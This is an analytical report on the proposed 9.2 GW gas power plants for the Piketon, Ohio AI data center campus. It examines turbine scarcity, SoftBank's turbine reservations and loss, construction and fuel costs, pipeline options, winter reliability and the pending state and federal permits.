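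About a third of a combined-cycle block's output comes from its steam turbine, so seven blocks need 14 large gas turbines, while a simple-cycle plant of the same capacity needs 21. A developer who chooses simple cycle to save construction time therefore needs 50% more gas turbines, which are in short supply.

### Why large turbines are scarce

Only GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make large gas turbines in quantity. Together they have more than three-quarters of the market, according to *“赌徒”孙正义，弃牌了？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网).

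The hardest parts to make are the blades and vanes just behind the burners, where the gas is hot enough to melt the metal. Foundries cast these parts from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal, with fine channels inside for cooling air, and then coat them with ceramic. Few foundries can do this reliably, and jet engine makers also buy from them. A new casting line needs experienced staff and years of testing before a turbine maker will trust its parts. The turbine makers were also slow to expand, because American orders had collapsed after a boom in the early 2000s and left them with idle factories.

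Phoenix reports that GE Vernova had 122 GW under contract when it announced its third-quarter results for 2026, with deliveries running into 2032. That is roughly 20 GW a year over about six years, so the Piketon plants' 9.2 GW would take up almost half a year of the company's output. Combined-cycle plants would need closer to a third of a year's output, because steam turbines would supply the rest of their power. About 80 percent of GE Vernova's orders came from traditional power customers, and 20 percent were explicitly for data centers.

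Phoenix cites JPMorgan figures for the whole industry, including Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy. Customers ordered a record 38 GW of gas turbines in the second quarter of 2026, and the bank expected orders of about 120 GW for the full year. The world's factories can make 60 to 70 GW a year, and Piketon alone would need 13 to 15 percent of that. If orders continue at this pace, the backlog will grow each year by most of a year's production. Mitsubishi Heavy said in 2025 that it would double its capacity over two years, but even if all three makers doubled theirs, they would only just keep up with the orders of 2026.

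JPMorgan puts the industry's backlog at two to three years of production, or 120 to 210 GW. GE Vernova's 122 GW would be more than half of that, and perhaps all of it, though the company is only one of three makers. The likely explanation is that GE Vernova's figure includes reservations and JPMorgan's counts only firm orders.

### Reservations and firm orders

A slot reservation holds a place in the turbine maker's production schedule. The customer pays a deposit, often nonrefundable, and may settle the model, price and delivery date later. A firm order fixes those terms, and the customer then pays in installments as the maker builds the turbine. Developers reserve slots before they have a permit, a site or a loan because the waiting list may grow by several years while they secure all three. Some reservations therefore never lead to a power plant.

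On November 10, 2026, SoftBank reported a loss of ¥597.2 billion ($3.73 billion) on power equipment for its American AI data centers, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). Of that, $2.85 billion was nonrefundable advances for manufacturing capacity and equipment, and $880 million came from changing contracts and settling with suppliers. SoftBank attributed the loss to its projects' changing requirements and named the Piketon campus as one of the projects the equipment was meant for.

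### What SoftBank bought and what it gave up

The buyer was SilverBands7 LLC, a subsidiary in which SoftBank Group and its Vision Fund 2 have invested, according to *软银调整美国AI数据中心发电设备采购计划，确认5972亿日元损失* (2026) by the Chinese business outlet Jiemian (界面新闻). SilverBands7 could be the SoftBank affiliate developing the gas plants, or it could just buy equipment for whichever company needs it. Phoenix reports that SilverBands7 began paying suppliers in April 2025 and had paid about $9.5 billion by the end of September 2026.

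SoftBank has not published a full list of its suppliers. Phoenix cites a Financial Times report that SoftBank had reserved about 170 turbines from GE Vernova through SB Energy, for around $10 billion. The Wall Street Journal put SoftBank's reservations at more than 13 GW, according to *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders* in Tom's Hardware.

If both figures describe the same equipment, the turbines average about 76 MW each. The largest machines produce 430 MW, so SoftBank probably reserved mostly small and mid-size turbines, perhaps with some large ones. This fits the high heat rate of the first gas plant, since small turbines usually run without a steam stage. Smaller turbines are also easier to transport and install, which makes the orders more useful for a quick start.

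Payments of $9.5 billion would cover almost the whole price of a $10 billion order, much more than a customer normally pays to reserve a manufacturing slot. So SoftBank has probably either bought other equipment too or signed larger contracts than the Financial Times reported.

Phoenix reports that SoftBank cut nearly 30 percent of its reservations and orders, though a Tom's Hardware headline suggests that it canceled all 13 GW. The smaller cut fits the accounts better, because the loss equals 39 percent of what SoftBank had paid, and a customer who canceled everything would probably lose more. According to EconoTimes, SoftBank may also receive up to $2.1 billion in rebates on equipment it buys over the next 10 years, which suggests that it still expects to do business with its suppliers. Shortly before the results, Elon Musk claimed that SoftBank was defaulting on turbines it did not need.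 SoftBank called that "simply not correct at all".

A 30 percent cut would leave SoftBank with a little over 9 GW, almost exactly what the gas plants need, though this is probably a coincidence. The figure may refer to money rather than megawatts, since the nonrefundable advances SoftBank lost come to about 30 percent of its payments. SoftBank also has other uses for turbines. In its FAST-41 application, SB Energy claimed a development pipeline of 17 GW of power generation, nearly twice the 9.2 GW for Piketon.

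Officials and executives have made two public statements about equipment for Piketon itself. In one, from March, the Department of Energy wrote that "long-lead items have already been secured" and gave high-voltage electrical equipment as its only example. High-voltage transformers and switchgear have long waiting lists, but they are used to carry power, and a campus that bought all its electricity from the grid would need them too. The department would naturally have mentioned turbines if it had known that any were secured.

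The second statement is more specific. At a public information event in the Pike County YMCA on August 27, an SB Energy executive told a Columbus Dispatch reporter that the turbines for the first phase had already been bought, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Massive OH Project Has Its Turbines; Changes the Utica Gas Math* (2026). Days later, SB Energy wrote in its stock market filing that nobody had contracted for the gas plants. Both can be true if SilverBands7 owns the turbines but no one has yet hired a company to build the plants.

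It is unclear whether the November loss affects these turbines. SoftBank booked the loss for the six months to September 30, so it may have been renegotiating its orders at the time of the YMCA event. But an executive would have had little reason to claim turbines for the first phase if SoftBank was about to cancel them, and the plant has since gone to Ohio regulators. The first gas plant probably has its turbines, although "first phase" could mean less than the full 1.77 GW.

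### The skeptics' case, eight months later

Dennis Wamsted, an energy analyst at the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis (IEEFA), was one of the first to question the project in public. "I would doubt that that thing ever gets built," he told Kowalski in *Trump deal for a $33B gas megaplant in Ohio faces huge hurdles*, an article from the week of the March ceremony. He was most doubtful about the announced size. He said that turbines were nearly sold out in the United States through 2029 or 2030, and that SB Energy would struggle to find skilled workers to build the plants. He added that the company might get turbines sooner by paying other companies to delay their projects.

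Wamsted was right that turbines were scarce, and the market has tightened since. A customer who joined GE Vernova's queue in late 2026 might wait until 2032, when SB Energy plans to finish the whole campus, or even later. But SoftBank was already in the queue. By early 2026 it had reserved more than 13 GW, which was part of the reason turbines were sold out. So the shortage is a weaker objection to the first gas plant than it seemed in March. How much the shortage matters for later plants depends on how much of that capacity SoftBank kept, and on whether it sends those turbines to Ohio or to its other projects.

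**Buying other companies' slots** could bring in some machines if SoftBank has kept too few, but its own loss raises doubts about how well this works. SoftBank forfeited $2.85 billion on 4 GW of unwanted slots, although in a market this tight it might have expected to sell them at a profit. Its contracts may have barred it from transferring the slots, which would let the makers keep the deposits and sell the slots again. Or few other buyers may have wanted the models it had reserved. In either case, a developer who needs turbines quickly will probably have to negotiate with and pay both the maker and the other customer. The slots that SoftBank gave up are presumably going to its competitors.

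**Japanese suppliers.** Japan is paying for the plants and would like Japanese companies to supply them. The only Japanese maker of the largest gas turbines is Mitsubishi Heavy, which is not among the 21 members of SoftBank's Portsmouth Consortium. Power Magazine's copy of the two governments' list of potential investments mentions Mitsubishi Heavy only in connection with nuclear reactors. For large gas and steam turbines, the list names GE Vernova, which could supply up to $25 billion of equipment. Mitsubishi Electric and Toshiba could help with generators, transformers and substations, which also have long waiting lists, but this would not shorten the wait for gas turbines. Mitsubishi Heavy might shorten it by giving a Japanese-financed project priority, but its other customers would have to wait longer, and there is no sign so far that it has offered.

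**Smaller machines** come from more manufacturers, and the likely size of SoftBank's turbines suggests that it has already chosen them. Utilities are choosing them too. In summer 2026, the Nebraska Public Power District broke ground on a plant that combines Siemens Energy turbines with engines from the Finnish company Wärtsilä (Larson, 2026, *Nebraska Public Power District Breaks Ground on 694-MW Princeton Road Station*).

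The supply of small machines is growing but is still modest next to 9.2 GW. Mesa Power Solutions, an American maker of gas generators, is expanding to 2 GW a year with a new factory in Wyoming, according to POWER Magazine's *Mesa Power Solutions Expands With $70 Million Wyoming Manufacturing Campus* (2026). At that rate, the Piketon plants would need the company's entire output for more than four and a half years. Hundreds of small units also need more maintenance than larger machines and usually cost more to fuel, which makes them less attractive for running a plant day and night for 30 years. They could plausibly cover the first few gigawatts at Piketon, or a gap of a year or two before larger machines arrive.

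**Building in stages** is the most convincing of the four answers, and it matches what the developers are doing. The first gas plant has about a fifth of the total capacity. If the rest followed evenly while the campus grows from 2028 through 2032, the developers would need about 1.84 GW of new capacity a year. That is about 9 percent of GE Vernova's yearly output, or 3 percent of the world's. A large customer with an early place in the queue could obtain that much.

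Building in stages also lets SoftBank build only two or three plants and cancel the others, forfeiting some deposits, if the data centers fill slowly. Staging therefore makes it more likely that a large gas plant will operate at Piketon, but it is little evidence that all 9.2 GW will, so Wamsted's doubt about the size is still reasonable.

A comparable project in Pennsylvania has begun receiving the turbines it ordered early. Homer City Energy Campus, a gas plant for data centers on the site of a former coal plant, had its first two large turbines in place by November 2026, according to WPXI's *Homer City Energy Campus installs first equipment* (2026). Its developers announced in April 2025 that GE Vernova would supply seven large turbines, for up to 4.5 GW. The project is about half the size of the Piketon plan, and it had a known turbine model and delivery schedule when it was announced.

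Labor may now be a harder problem than turbines, because nobody can reserve electricians and welders years in advance. The Department of Energy expects more than 10,000 construction jobs over four years for the power plants, pipeline, transmission lines and data centers together. The developer of an 800 MW gas plant planned in Fayette County, Ohio, expects 500 construction jobs, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Bluegrass Power Plans $3B Gas-Fired Plant in Fayette County, OH*. At that ratio, building all 9.2 GW at once would take about 5,750 workers for the gas plants alone. Pike County has fewer than 30,000 residents, so most of the workers would have to come from elsewhere.

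Other projects will compete for the same workers. Appalachian Power, a sister company of AEP Ohio, plans to spend $17 billion on new gas plants, according to *Appalachian Power Investing Nearly $25 Billion For Gas and Coal Power Plants* (Proctor, 2026). The governor of West Virginia, which is just across the Ohio River from southern Ohio, announced the plan. Building in stages would help because one crew could move from plant to plant, but the data centers would need electricians at the same time.

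### What $3,600 per kilowatt might include

Engineers compare the cost of power plants by dividing the total by the capacity. For the gas plants at Piketon, that gives

$33.3 billion ÷ 9.2 million kilowatts ≈ $3,620 per kilowatt.

Other gas plants priced in 2025 and 2026 vary widely. The last column shows what 9.2 GW would cost at each plant's price.

| Plant | Capacity | Announced cost | Cost per kilowatt | 9.2 GW at that price |
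| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chestnut Run, Ohio | 1,300 MW | $2 billion | $1,540 | $14 billion |
| Homer City, Pennsylvania | up to 4,500 MW | $10 billion | $2,220 | $20 billion |
| Bluegrass, Ohio | 800 MW | $2.5–3 billion | $3,130–3,750 | $29–35 billion |
| Piketon gas plants, Ohio | 9,200 MW | $33.3 billion | $3,620 | $33 billion |
| Princeton Road, Nebraska | 694 MW | $3.1 billion | $4,470 | $41 billion |

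Chestnut Run is by far the cheapest. The Ohio Power Siting Board approved it in August, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio OKs First Non-Data-Center Gas Plant Since 2019 in Carroll Co* (2026). It is in the middle of the Utica gas field, so it should not need a long pipeline. Its developers may also have priced their turbines earlier.

Bluegrass, the Fayette County plant, costs almost the same per kilowatt as Piketon and may be the better comparison. It is meant to supply nearby industrial customers, such as a battery factory owned by Honda and LG, without a connection to the main grid. A plant like that needs its own spare units, which raise the cost of each kilowatt it can reliably supply. The Piketon plants would have some of the same costs if they have to keep data centers running through breakdowns. Princeton Road is expensive at least partly because it can burn a second fuel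 as well as gas, and because a small plant has fewer kilowatts over which to spread its fixed costs.

$33.3 billion is high for a large gas plant but within the range of recent prices. It would be harder to explain if all the plants turn out to be simple cycle, which ordinarily costs much less per kilowatt. The total probably includes more than the plants themselves. JBIC says the project it is lending to includes transmission lines, and the money may also cover gas connections, spare turbines, interest during construction and a reserve for rising prices. If SoftBank did reserve 13 GW of turbines for $10 billion, it paid about $770 per kilowatt. At that price, turbines for 9.2 GW would cost $7.1 billion, or about a fifth of the total.

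The $33 billion figure is also older than the design. The Commerce Department published it in February, when the developer had not yet decided where the turbines would stand. It is better read as the amount the two governments were prepared to invest than as a builder's estimate, and the final cost could be well above or below it.

Wamsted told Kowalski that he could not fathom how a plant at this price would be cost-competitive with sources such as renewables and batteries. If the owner has to recover the construction cost over 20 years at 8 percent interest, and the plants run at a capacity factor of 85 percent, construction would add about $50 to the cost of each megawatt-hour, before fuel. At Chestnut Run's price, it would add about $21. If the plants ran at 60 percent, the figure for Piketon would rise to about $70.

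In an ordinary power market, a new plant with a cost disadvantage of $29 per megawatt-hour against a rival in the same state would be a poor investment. Data centers are less sensitive to the price of electricity. SB Energy's planned spending on data centers averages nearly $20 billion per gigawatt, so a gas plant at $3.6 billion per gigawatt adds less than a fifth to that. OpenAI could accept expensive electricity if the alternative were to leave finished buildings idle until a cheaper supply was available. The high cost would matter most if the data centers needed less power than planned and the owner had to sell the rest on the regional grid, where buyers have no such reason to pay more.

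## Where would the gas come from?

Appalachian wells produce far more gas than the Piketon plants could burn, but delivering it to them would require a new pipeline. Filings from autumn 2026 describe a proposed 33-mile line. It is unclear who would own the line or how much gas it would carry. Neither SoftBank nor SB Energy has announced a contract for the gas.

### How much the plants would burn

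At full output, 9.2 GW of gas plants would generate 220,800 megawatt-hours a day. A cubic foot of pipeline gas contains about 1,037 Btu. With the heat rate of a good combined-cycle plant, 6.4 million Btu per megawatt-hour, the plants would need

220,800 × 6.4 million ÷ 1,037 ≈ 1.36 billion cubic feet (Bcf) a day.

Simple-cycle plants that use 10 million Btu per megawatt-hour would need about 2.13 Bcf a day.

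Jimmy Stewart, president of the Ohio Gas Association, gave Kowalski an estimate of 1.2 Bcf a day, or about a fifth of Ohio's gas production. Efficient plants would use 1.36 Bcf a day at full output, so 1.2 Bcf would run them at 88 percent. If all the plants were simple cycle, it would run them at only 56 percent.

Stewart's estimate looks low when compared with the first gas plant. That plant appears to be simple cycle, and Oil & Gas Watch reports greenhouse gas emissions of 9 million tons a year for it, which corresponds to about 0.41 Bcf of gas a day. That is a third of Stewart's total for less than a fifth of the capacity.

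Ohio produces about 6 Bcf of gas a day. The Appalachian region (Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia) produces about 35 Bcf a day, roughly a third of the national total. The table compares the plants' needs at full output with state and regional production.

| | Gas per day | Share of Ohio production | Share of Appalachian production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First gas plant, simple cycle | 0.41 Bcf | 7% | 1% |
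| All 9.2 GW, combined cycle | 1.36 Bcf | 23% | 4% |
| All 9.2 GW, simple cycle | 2.13 Bcf | 35% | 6% |

Ohio's customers use about 3.5 Bcf of gas a day, and much of the rest of the state's production goes to other places. Ohio's consumption could rise by 40 to 60 percent because of the Piketon plants without exceeding the state's production. However, most of Ohio's gas comes from the Utica shale in the eastern part of the state, and Pike County is well southwest of the main drilling area.

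### The 33-mile pipeline

In its March fact sheet, the Department of Energy mentioned a "new interstate gas pipeline" that would support the additional generation, but gave no owner, route or capacity. In October, Salley reported that the permitting records for the campus included a proposal for a 33-mile gas pipeline. The two are probably the same pipeline, but nobody has confirmed it.

SB Energy may not build the gas pipeline itself. Its *Application for Section 401 Water Quality Certification* (2026), filed with Ohio EPA in May, lists power lines, substations and access roads but no gas pipeline. The list in the company's FAST-41 notice is almost identical. Both lists end in "etc.", so the omission is weak evidence, but pipeline companies usually build and own the pipelines that feed large power plants.

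Either the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) or the Ohio Power Siting Board could have authority over the line. FERC approves interstate pipelines. A line entirely within Ohio can count as interstate, depending mainly on whether it is part of a system that moves gas between states. The Ohio board would normally decide if a separate Ohio company took gas from an interstate pipeline and delivered it only within the state.

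The line was not on the list of major pipeline applications pending at FERC (2026) on September 24. The only two projects on the list that involve Ohio are a 12-mile line shared with Indiana and Kentucky and a project that adds compression in Ohio but no new pipe. The list leaves out routine work under FERC's blanket program, but a 33-mile line big enough for Piketon would almost certainly exceed that program's cost limit. So either the developer had not yet applied to FERC, or it intends to apply to the state instead. An SB Energy spokesperson told New Project Media in the spring that the company was coordinating with the siting board on "the gas and transmission", which could refer to a pipeline or just to the gas plants.

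The choice affects landowners and the schedule. FERC approval gives a pipeline company the right of eminent domain, so it can go to court to obtain land from owners who refuse to sell access, according to a Federal Register notice (2026) about a Texas Gas Transmission project. Approval can also be slow. FERC's *Order Issuing Certificate and Approving Abandonment* (2020) came 22 months after Columbia Gas Transmission applied in March 2018 to replace a pipeline in southern Ohio. Applications for two lines of about 40 miles in Kentucky had been pending for 10 and 11 months when FERC published its September list. An application filed at the start of 2027 could therefore win approval anywhere from early to late 2028, and construction would follow. SB Energy plans to open its first data center capacity in 2028, so a FERC-regulated line would probably not be ready in time.

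Landowners may also resist. Marcellus Drilling News' *Battle Brewing Over 42-Mile TC Energy Kentucky Pipe for Gas Plant* (2026) describes a dispute over one of the Kentucky lines, the Maysville Project, which would let a coal plant burn up to 50 percent gas.

The developer has not published a cost for the pipeline. At $10 million per mile, a plausible price for a large pipeline in hilly country, 33 miles would cost about $330 million. That is about 1 percent of the $33.3 billion announced for the gas plants, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle.

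### Which pipelines pass nearby?

At least three interstate pipeline systems run through the counties next to Pike County:

- **Tennessee Gas Pipeline** crosses Scioto County, directly to the south, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline (FERC) Reissuance*. It belongs to Kinder Morgan.
- **Texas Eastern**, which belongs to Enbridge, has lines in Scioto and Lawrence counties, according to the U.S. Forest Service's *Texas Eastern Transmission Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline (FERC) Reissuance*.
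- **Columbia Gas Transmission**, a TC Energy subsidiary, has a line through Jackson County, directly to the east. Its replacement project there called for about 66 miles of new 36-inch pipe in place of 20- and 24-inch pipe, according to S&P Global.

A 33-mile line from the campus could plausibly reach any of these three systems. Kinder Morgan is the most obvious candidate to build the line because it owns one of the systems and belongs to SoftBank's Portsmouth Consortium, but this evidence is only circumstantial.

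The larger Rockies Express pipeline crosses Ohio farther north and can carry up to 2.6 Bcf a day westward, according to RBN Energy. If all 9.2 GW at Piketon were simple cycle, the plants could use more than 80 percent of that capacity, so they could not rely on a pipeline's spare capacity alone.

Two proposed expansions could bring more gas into the area. Marcellus Drilling News' *TGP Launches Open Season to Flow More M-U Molecules South* (2026) reports that Tennessee Gas Pipeline asked shippers in July whether they wanted up to 0.53 Bcf a day of new capacity from Pennsylvania south through Ohio. That capacity would be enough for the first gas plant, though shippers farther south may want all of it. TC Energy plans to add 0.8 Bcf a day, and possibly 2 Bcf, to its Columbia system by 2030, mostly for power generation. RBN Energy reports that a 20-year contract with an unidentified utility supports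 the project. The size and date would suit Piketon, but neither SB Energy nor SoftBank is a utility, and no company has linked the contract to the campus.

### How much of the 9.2 GW could one line feed?

A pipeline's capacity depends much more on its diameter than on its length. If the pressures stay the same, the flow through a long pipe rises with roughly the 2.5th power of its diameter. A 42-inch pipe is 40 percent wider than a 30-inch one but can carry about 2.3 times as much gas. Higher pressure and more compressors also increase the flow.

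Two other proposals are the Maysville Project in Kentucky and a 50-mile line from Pennsylvania to Clarington, a gas trading hub in eastern Ohio, which Marcellus Drilling News covers in *EQT Quietly Launches Open Season for New 1 Bcf/d PA-OH Pipeline* (2026). A third, Kinder Morgan's Southeast Connector, is the largest of the three. It is much longer and would take Appalachian gas to the Southeast. The last two columns of the table show how much generation each line's planned capacity could support, with plants running at full output.

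| Pipeline | Diameter | Capacity per day | Simple cycle | Combined cycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maysville | 30 inches | 0.34 Bcf | 1.5 GW | 2.3 GW |
| EQT's line to Clarington | 42 inches | 1 Bcf | 4.3 GW | 6.8 GW |
| Southeast Connector | 48 inches | 2.6–3.7 Bcf | 11–16 GW | 18–25 GW |

A line like Maysville would not quite fuel the first gas plant at full output. EQT's 42-inch line would fuel about half of the 9.2 GW with simple-cycle plants and nearly three-quarters with combined-cycle plants. To fuel all 9.2 GW, the 33-mile line would have to carry more gas than EQT's, or the campus would need a second pipeline. A second pipeline would also protect the campus if the first failed.

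Building a wide pipe at the start would make sense, because most of the work of clearing land and digging a trench is the same for a narrow one. Pipeline companies also hope to win other customers along the route. S&P Global reports that Williams' chief executive, Chad Zamarin, sees the pipeline his company is building for a Meta data center in Utah as an artery for future gas demand, like its Aristotle project in Ohio. But SoftBank's affiliate may not want to pay for capacity that plants would not use until 2032, if they get built at all. The pipe diameter in the eventual application will be one of the better clues to how much of the 9.2 GW the developers actually expect to build.

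### Firm service and supply contracts

Pipeline companies sell capacity in two main ways, as firm or interruptible service. A customer with firm service reserves a fixed amount of capacity and pays for it every month, used or not, and the pipeline company must carry the customer's gas every day except in emergencies. Interruptible service is cheaper because the customer pays only when gas flows, but the company can cut it off when firm customers need the capacity. Cutoffs are most likely on the coldest days, when gas utilities use all the capacity they have reserved for heating homes.

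Many gas plants use interruptible service because they run only part of the time and can shut down when gas is scarce. A plant that supplies an AI data center day and night has much more reason to buy firm service. Some developers have already done so. S&P Global reports that Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, has signed agreements for firm delivery to Nexus Hubbard, a planned AI campus in Texas with its own power supply.

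If firm service cost 40 cents per million Btu per day, reserving pipeline capacity for all 9.2 GW would cost about $206 million a year with combined-cycle plants, or about $320 million with simple-cycle plants. That covers only transport. The plants' owner would also have to buy the gas, either day to day at the market price or under a longer contract with a producer.

Other developers in the region have announced such contracts. In August, the developer CPV and the gas producer EQT signed a 10-year deal to fuel a 2,100 MW plant in West Virginia, according to the same trade publication that reported EQT's pipeline plan. Marcellus Drilling News' *OpenAI Signs 10 GW Ohio Data Center Lease, Utica Gas Wins Big* (2026), also from August, tells Ohio landowners that the gas for Piketon will come from under their land. No producer has announced a sale to Piketon, though the guess is reasonable given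 the geography. The lack of a contract is not alarming while the plants are still seeking permits, but a lender would want to see one before paying for construction. Producers may also ask for better terms once they know that a $33 billion project depends on their gas.

### What happens in a severe cold spell?

Gas supply and power plants can fail together, as they did during Winter Storm Elliott just before Christmas 2022. When temperatures plunged across the eastern United States, about 47 GW of generation in PJM's region, nearly a quarter of its capacity, was unexpectedly unavailable at the worst point. Gas plants made up about 70 percent of that. Some had frozen equipment or mechanical trouble, and others could not get fuel. PJM avoided cutting off customers, but utilities in Tennessee and the Carolinas had to impose rolling blackouts.

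The fuel problem began at the wells, where water comes up with the gas and can freeze in valves and pipes at the surface. A joint inquiry by FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that output fell by about 54 percent in the Utica field and 23 percent in the neighboring Marcellus, the two most likely sources of gas for Piketon. Firm pipeline service would have given only partial protection, because it guarantees space in the pipeline but not a supply of gas.

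Since Winter Storm Elliott, regulators have tightened the rules on preparing power plants for cold, and PJM has begun calling on generators earlier before a storm. In January 2025, PJM met a record winter demand of more than 140 GW with far fewer plant failures than during Elliott. But during a severe storm in January 2026, the Department of Energy still issued emergency orders that let grid operators call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. Data centers and new gas plants also keep increasing the region's demand for gas on its coldest days.

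If the Piketon plants shared one pipeline, a fuel shortage would hit them all at once, unlike the breakdown of a single turbine. If they lost half their gas while the campus was drawing 9 GW, the campus would have to take about 4.5 GW from the grid just when PJM had little to spare, or shut down computers. Of the two kinds of emergency help DOE promised, cutting the campus's electricity use is more credible in a cold spell than supplying backup power, which might depend on the same gas.

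The usual protection against a gas interruption is a second fuel, and many turbines can switch to diesel stored on site. The public plans for Piketon give no clear sign of a backup fuel. Neither of SB Energy's May applications lists fuel tanks, but the lists are open-ended, so the omission doesn't rule them out.

At full output on backup diesel, the first gas plant would burn about 3 million gallons a day, or roughly 340 tanker truckloads. Nobody could deliver that much on icy roads, so the owner would have to store more than 9 million gallons before a storm to cover three days. A second pipeline connection, or a contract for gas from underground storage, might be more practical for the campus as a whole. The data centers may also have their own emergency generators, but operators usually install those for short grid failures.

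### Would one buyer raise gas prices?

Stewart expects no shortage. The Ohio Gas Association represents an industry that would benefit from the project, but the production figures support his view that there is enough gas. Ohio already exports much of its gas, and its power plants can buy from other states. Kowalski also concludes that supply should not be a hurdle for at least the first decade, but warns that a big jump in demand could raise prices for everyone in the region.

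How much prices rise depends on how readily producers drill more and other customers use less:

price increase ≈ increase in demand ÷ combined responsiveness of supply and demand.

If combined responsiveness is 1, a 1 percent price increase closes a 1 percent gap between demand and supply, so the 4 percent of extra demand from combined-cycle plants would raise Appalachian prices by about 4 percent. Over a few months, when producers have little time to drill, responsiveness might be only 0.25, and the same demand would raise prices by about 16 percent. With simple-cycle plants, the increases would be about 6 and 24 percent. These illustrative figures treat Appalachia as a separate market, but pipelines to other regions spread some of the effect over a much larger one.

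Producers should be able to keep up with the new demand, helped by the plants' gradual schedule. If the plants open at an even pace from 2028 through 2032, they will add 0.3 to 0.4 Bcf a day of demand each year, or about 1 percent of Appalachian production. In the second quarter of 2026, drilling in Pennsylvania was down 15 percent and the gas price was down 11 percent, according to Marcellus Drilling News, which suggests that producers were holding back for lack of demand.

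The better argument for higher prices is that Piketon will have a lot of competition for gas. Appalachian gas has often been cheap because producers lacked enough pipelines to sell it elsewhere, and companies are now trying to build more. Kinder Morgan has decided to go ahead with the Southeast Connector and has awarded capacity to 20 bidders, which could raise the line's capacity from 2.6 to 3.7 Bcf a day, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Southeast Connector Update* (2026). The Ohio River Valley Institute's *The Borealis pipeline will bring more Appalachian gas to the Midwest* describes a proposed 180-mile line across Ohio that would carry another 2 Bcf a day toward the Midwest and the Gulf Coast. Tennessee Gas Pipeline's proposal and a Mountain Valley Pipeline expansion pending at FERC would bring the total to between 5.7 and 6.8 Bcf a day. Some of these projects may carry the same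 gas on different parts of its route, and some may never get built. Even half the total would be more than the Piketon plants could burn.

Exports of liquefied natural gas (LNG) also draw gas toward the Gulf Coast. FERC's September list includes three pipeline projects by the LNG exporters Cheniere and Venture Global, in Louisiana and Texas, with a combined capacity of about 5.6 Bcf a day. These projects can affect the price of Appalachian gas even if they use none of it, because any extra demand on the Gulf Coast makes it more attractive to send gas there.

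Ohio regulators approved an 800 MW gas plant on November 19 for a data center closer to Piketon, in Pickaway County, according to J News Network's *State approves 800 MW gas plant to power Ashville data center campus* (2026). CPV plans a 1,450 MW plant in Fayette County, and Williams is building power plants for Meta elsewhere in the state, as Fortune (2026) reports. Each project is small compared with the one at Piketon, but together they could need a few tenths of a Bcf of gas a day.

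In January 2026, the US Energy Information Administration forecast that the national benchmark gas price would average about $3.50 per million Btu in 2026 and $4.60 in 2027, mainly because LNG exports would grow faster than production. That forecast is now almost a year old and does not cover the years when most of the Piketon plants would open, but a price rise of that size would add substantially to their fuel costs. At a capacity factor of 85 percent, 9.2 GW of combined-cycle plants would spend about $1.5 billion a year on gas at $3.50 and $2.0 billion at $4.60. Simple-cycle plants would spend about $2.4 billion and $3.2 billion.

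Andrew Thomas of Cleveland State University's Energy Policy Center told Kowalski that Ohio was already betting heavily on gas and would not want to see prices double. Piketon alone is unlikely to double them. But OpenAI would probably keep its computers running if prices rose, since fuel is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Households and factories would then have to cut their gas use more, and Ohio's gas customers would pay more even if the region never ran short.

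## What permits are needed, and when could the plants run?

As of early December 2026, construction of the first gas plant could not begin because it still needed a certificate from the Ohio Power Siting Board and an air permit from Ohio EPA. SB Energy wants it running by the end of 2028, which is possible but leaves almost no time for delays. The full 9.2 GW is unlikely to run before the second half of 2031.

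### The approvals, one by one

| Approval | Who decides | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siting certificate | Ohio Power Siting Board | Location, design and effects of the first gas plant | Public hearing on December 10 |
| Air permit | Ohio EPA | Emissions from the first gas plant | Application from autumn 2026, pending |
| Wastewater permit | Ohio EPA | Discharges from the gas plant into streams | Probably necessary, status unclear |
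| Section 401 certification | Ohio EPA | Whether filling streams and wetlands meets state water standards | Comments closed November 12, decision pending |
| Isolated wetland permit | Ohio EPA | Wetlands that federal law does not protect | Comments closed November 12, decision pending |
| Section 404 permit | Army Corps of Engineers | Filling streams and wetlands that federal law protects | Application from May 27, pending |
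| Wildlife consultation | Fish and Wildlife Service | Harm to endangered bats | Under way since at least May |
| DOE environmental review | Department of Energy | Use of federal land, and possibly federal ownership of the plants | Not on the federal timetable in August |
| Construction stormwater authorization | Ohio EPA | Runoff from clearing and grading | Approved by late October |

Each later gas plant will need its own siting certificate and air permit, and the pipeline and grid connection need separate approvals.

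The siting certificate is the most important of these for the gas plant. The board decides whether anyone may build a large power plant in Ohio and on what conditions. It has no authority over data centers, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). A plant on federal land might have been exempt from state review, but in the spring an official told New Project Media there was consensus at the board that state authority applied.

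The board can approve plants quickly. Marcellus Drilling News first wrote about the Chestnut Run plant in April 2026, and the board certified it on August 20. On November 19 it approved gas plants for data centers in Fairfield and Pickaway counties, four months after Farm and Dairy's *OPSB schedules local hearings for 2 proposed natural gas plants* (2026) announced their hearings. The Fairfield plant, at 1,350 MW, is not much smaller than the first Piketon plant. The Piketon hearing had been scheduled by mid-November, so another four-month interval would put the certificate in mid-March 2027. It could take longer, because the Fairfield and Pickaway plants will not connect to the grid.

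The timing of the air permit is harder to predict. Ohio EPA's database had no air permit application for the project in August, but by October the agency's records included one for a gas plant of up to 1.77 GW. Ohio EPA normally publishes a draft permit and takes comments before it decides, and the Clean Air Act gives it up to a year to do so after an application is complete. Pennsylvania regulators held a hearing on the air permit for the 4.5 GW Homer City plant on September 17, 2025, and had issued the permit by November 19, according to PA Environment Daily (2025). If Ohio EPA holds its hearing early in 2027 and moves as fast, it could issue the permit that spring.

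The water permits concern 14 streams and 18 wetlands in the Lower Scioto River watershed, according to *Ohio EPA to take public comment Nov. 4 on PORTS wetland permits* (Salley, 2026). The applicant is Portsmouth DevCo, LLC. The Army Corps cannot issue its permit until Ohio EPA certifies the project or waives certification. Federal law gives the state at most a year to decide, so the deadline for the May application is late May 2027.

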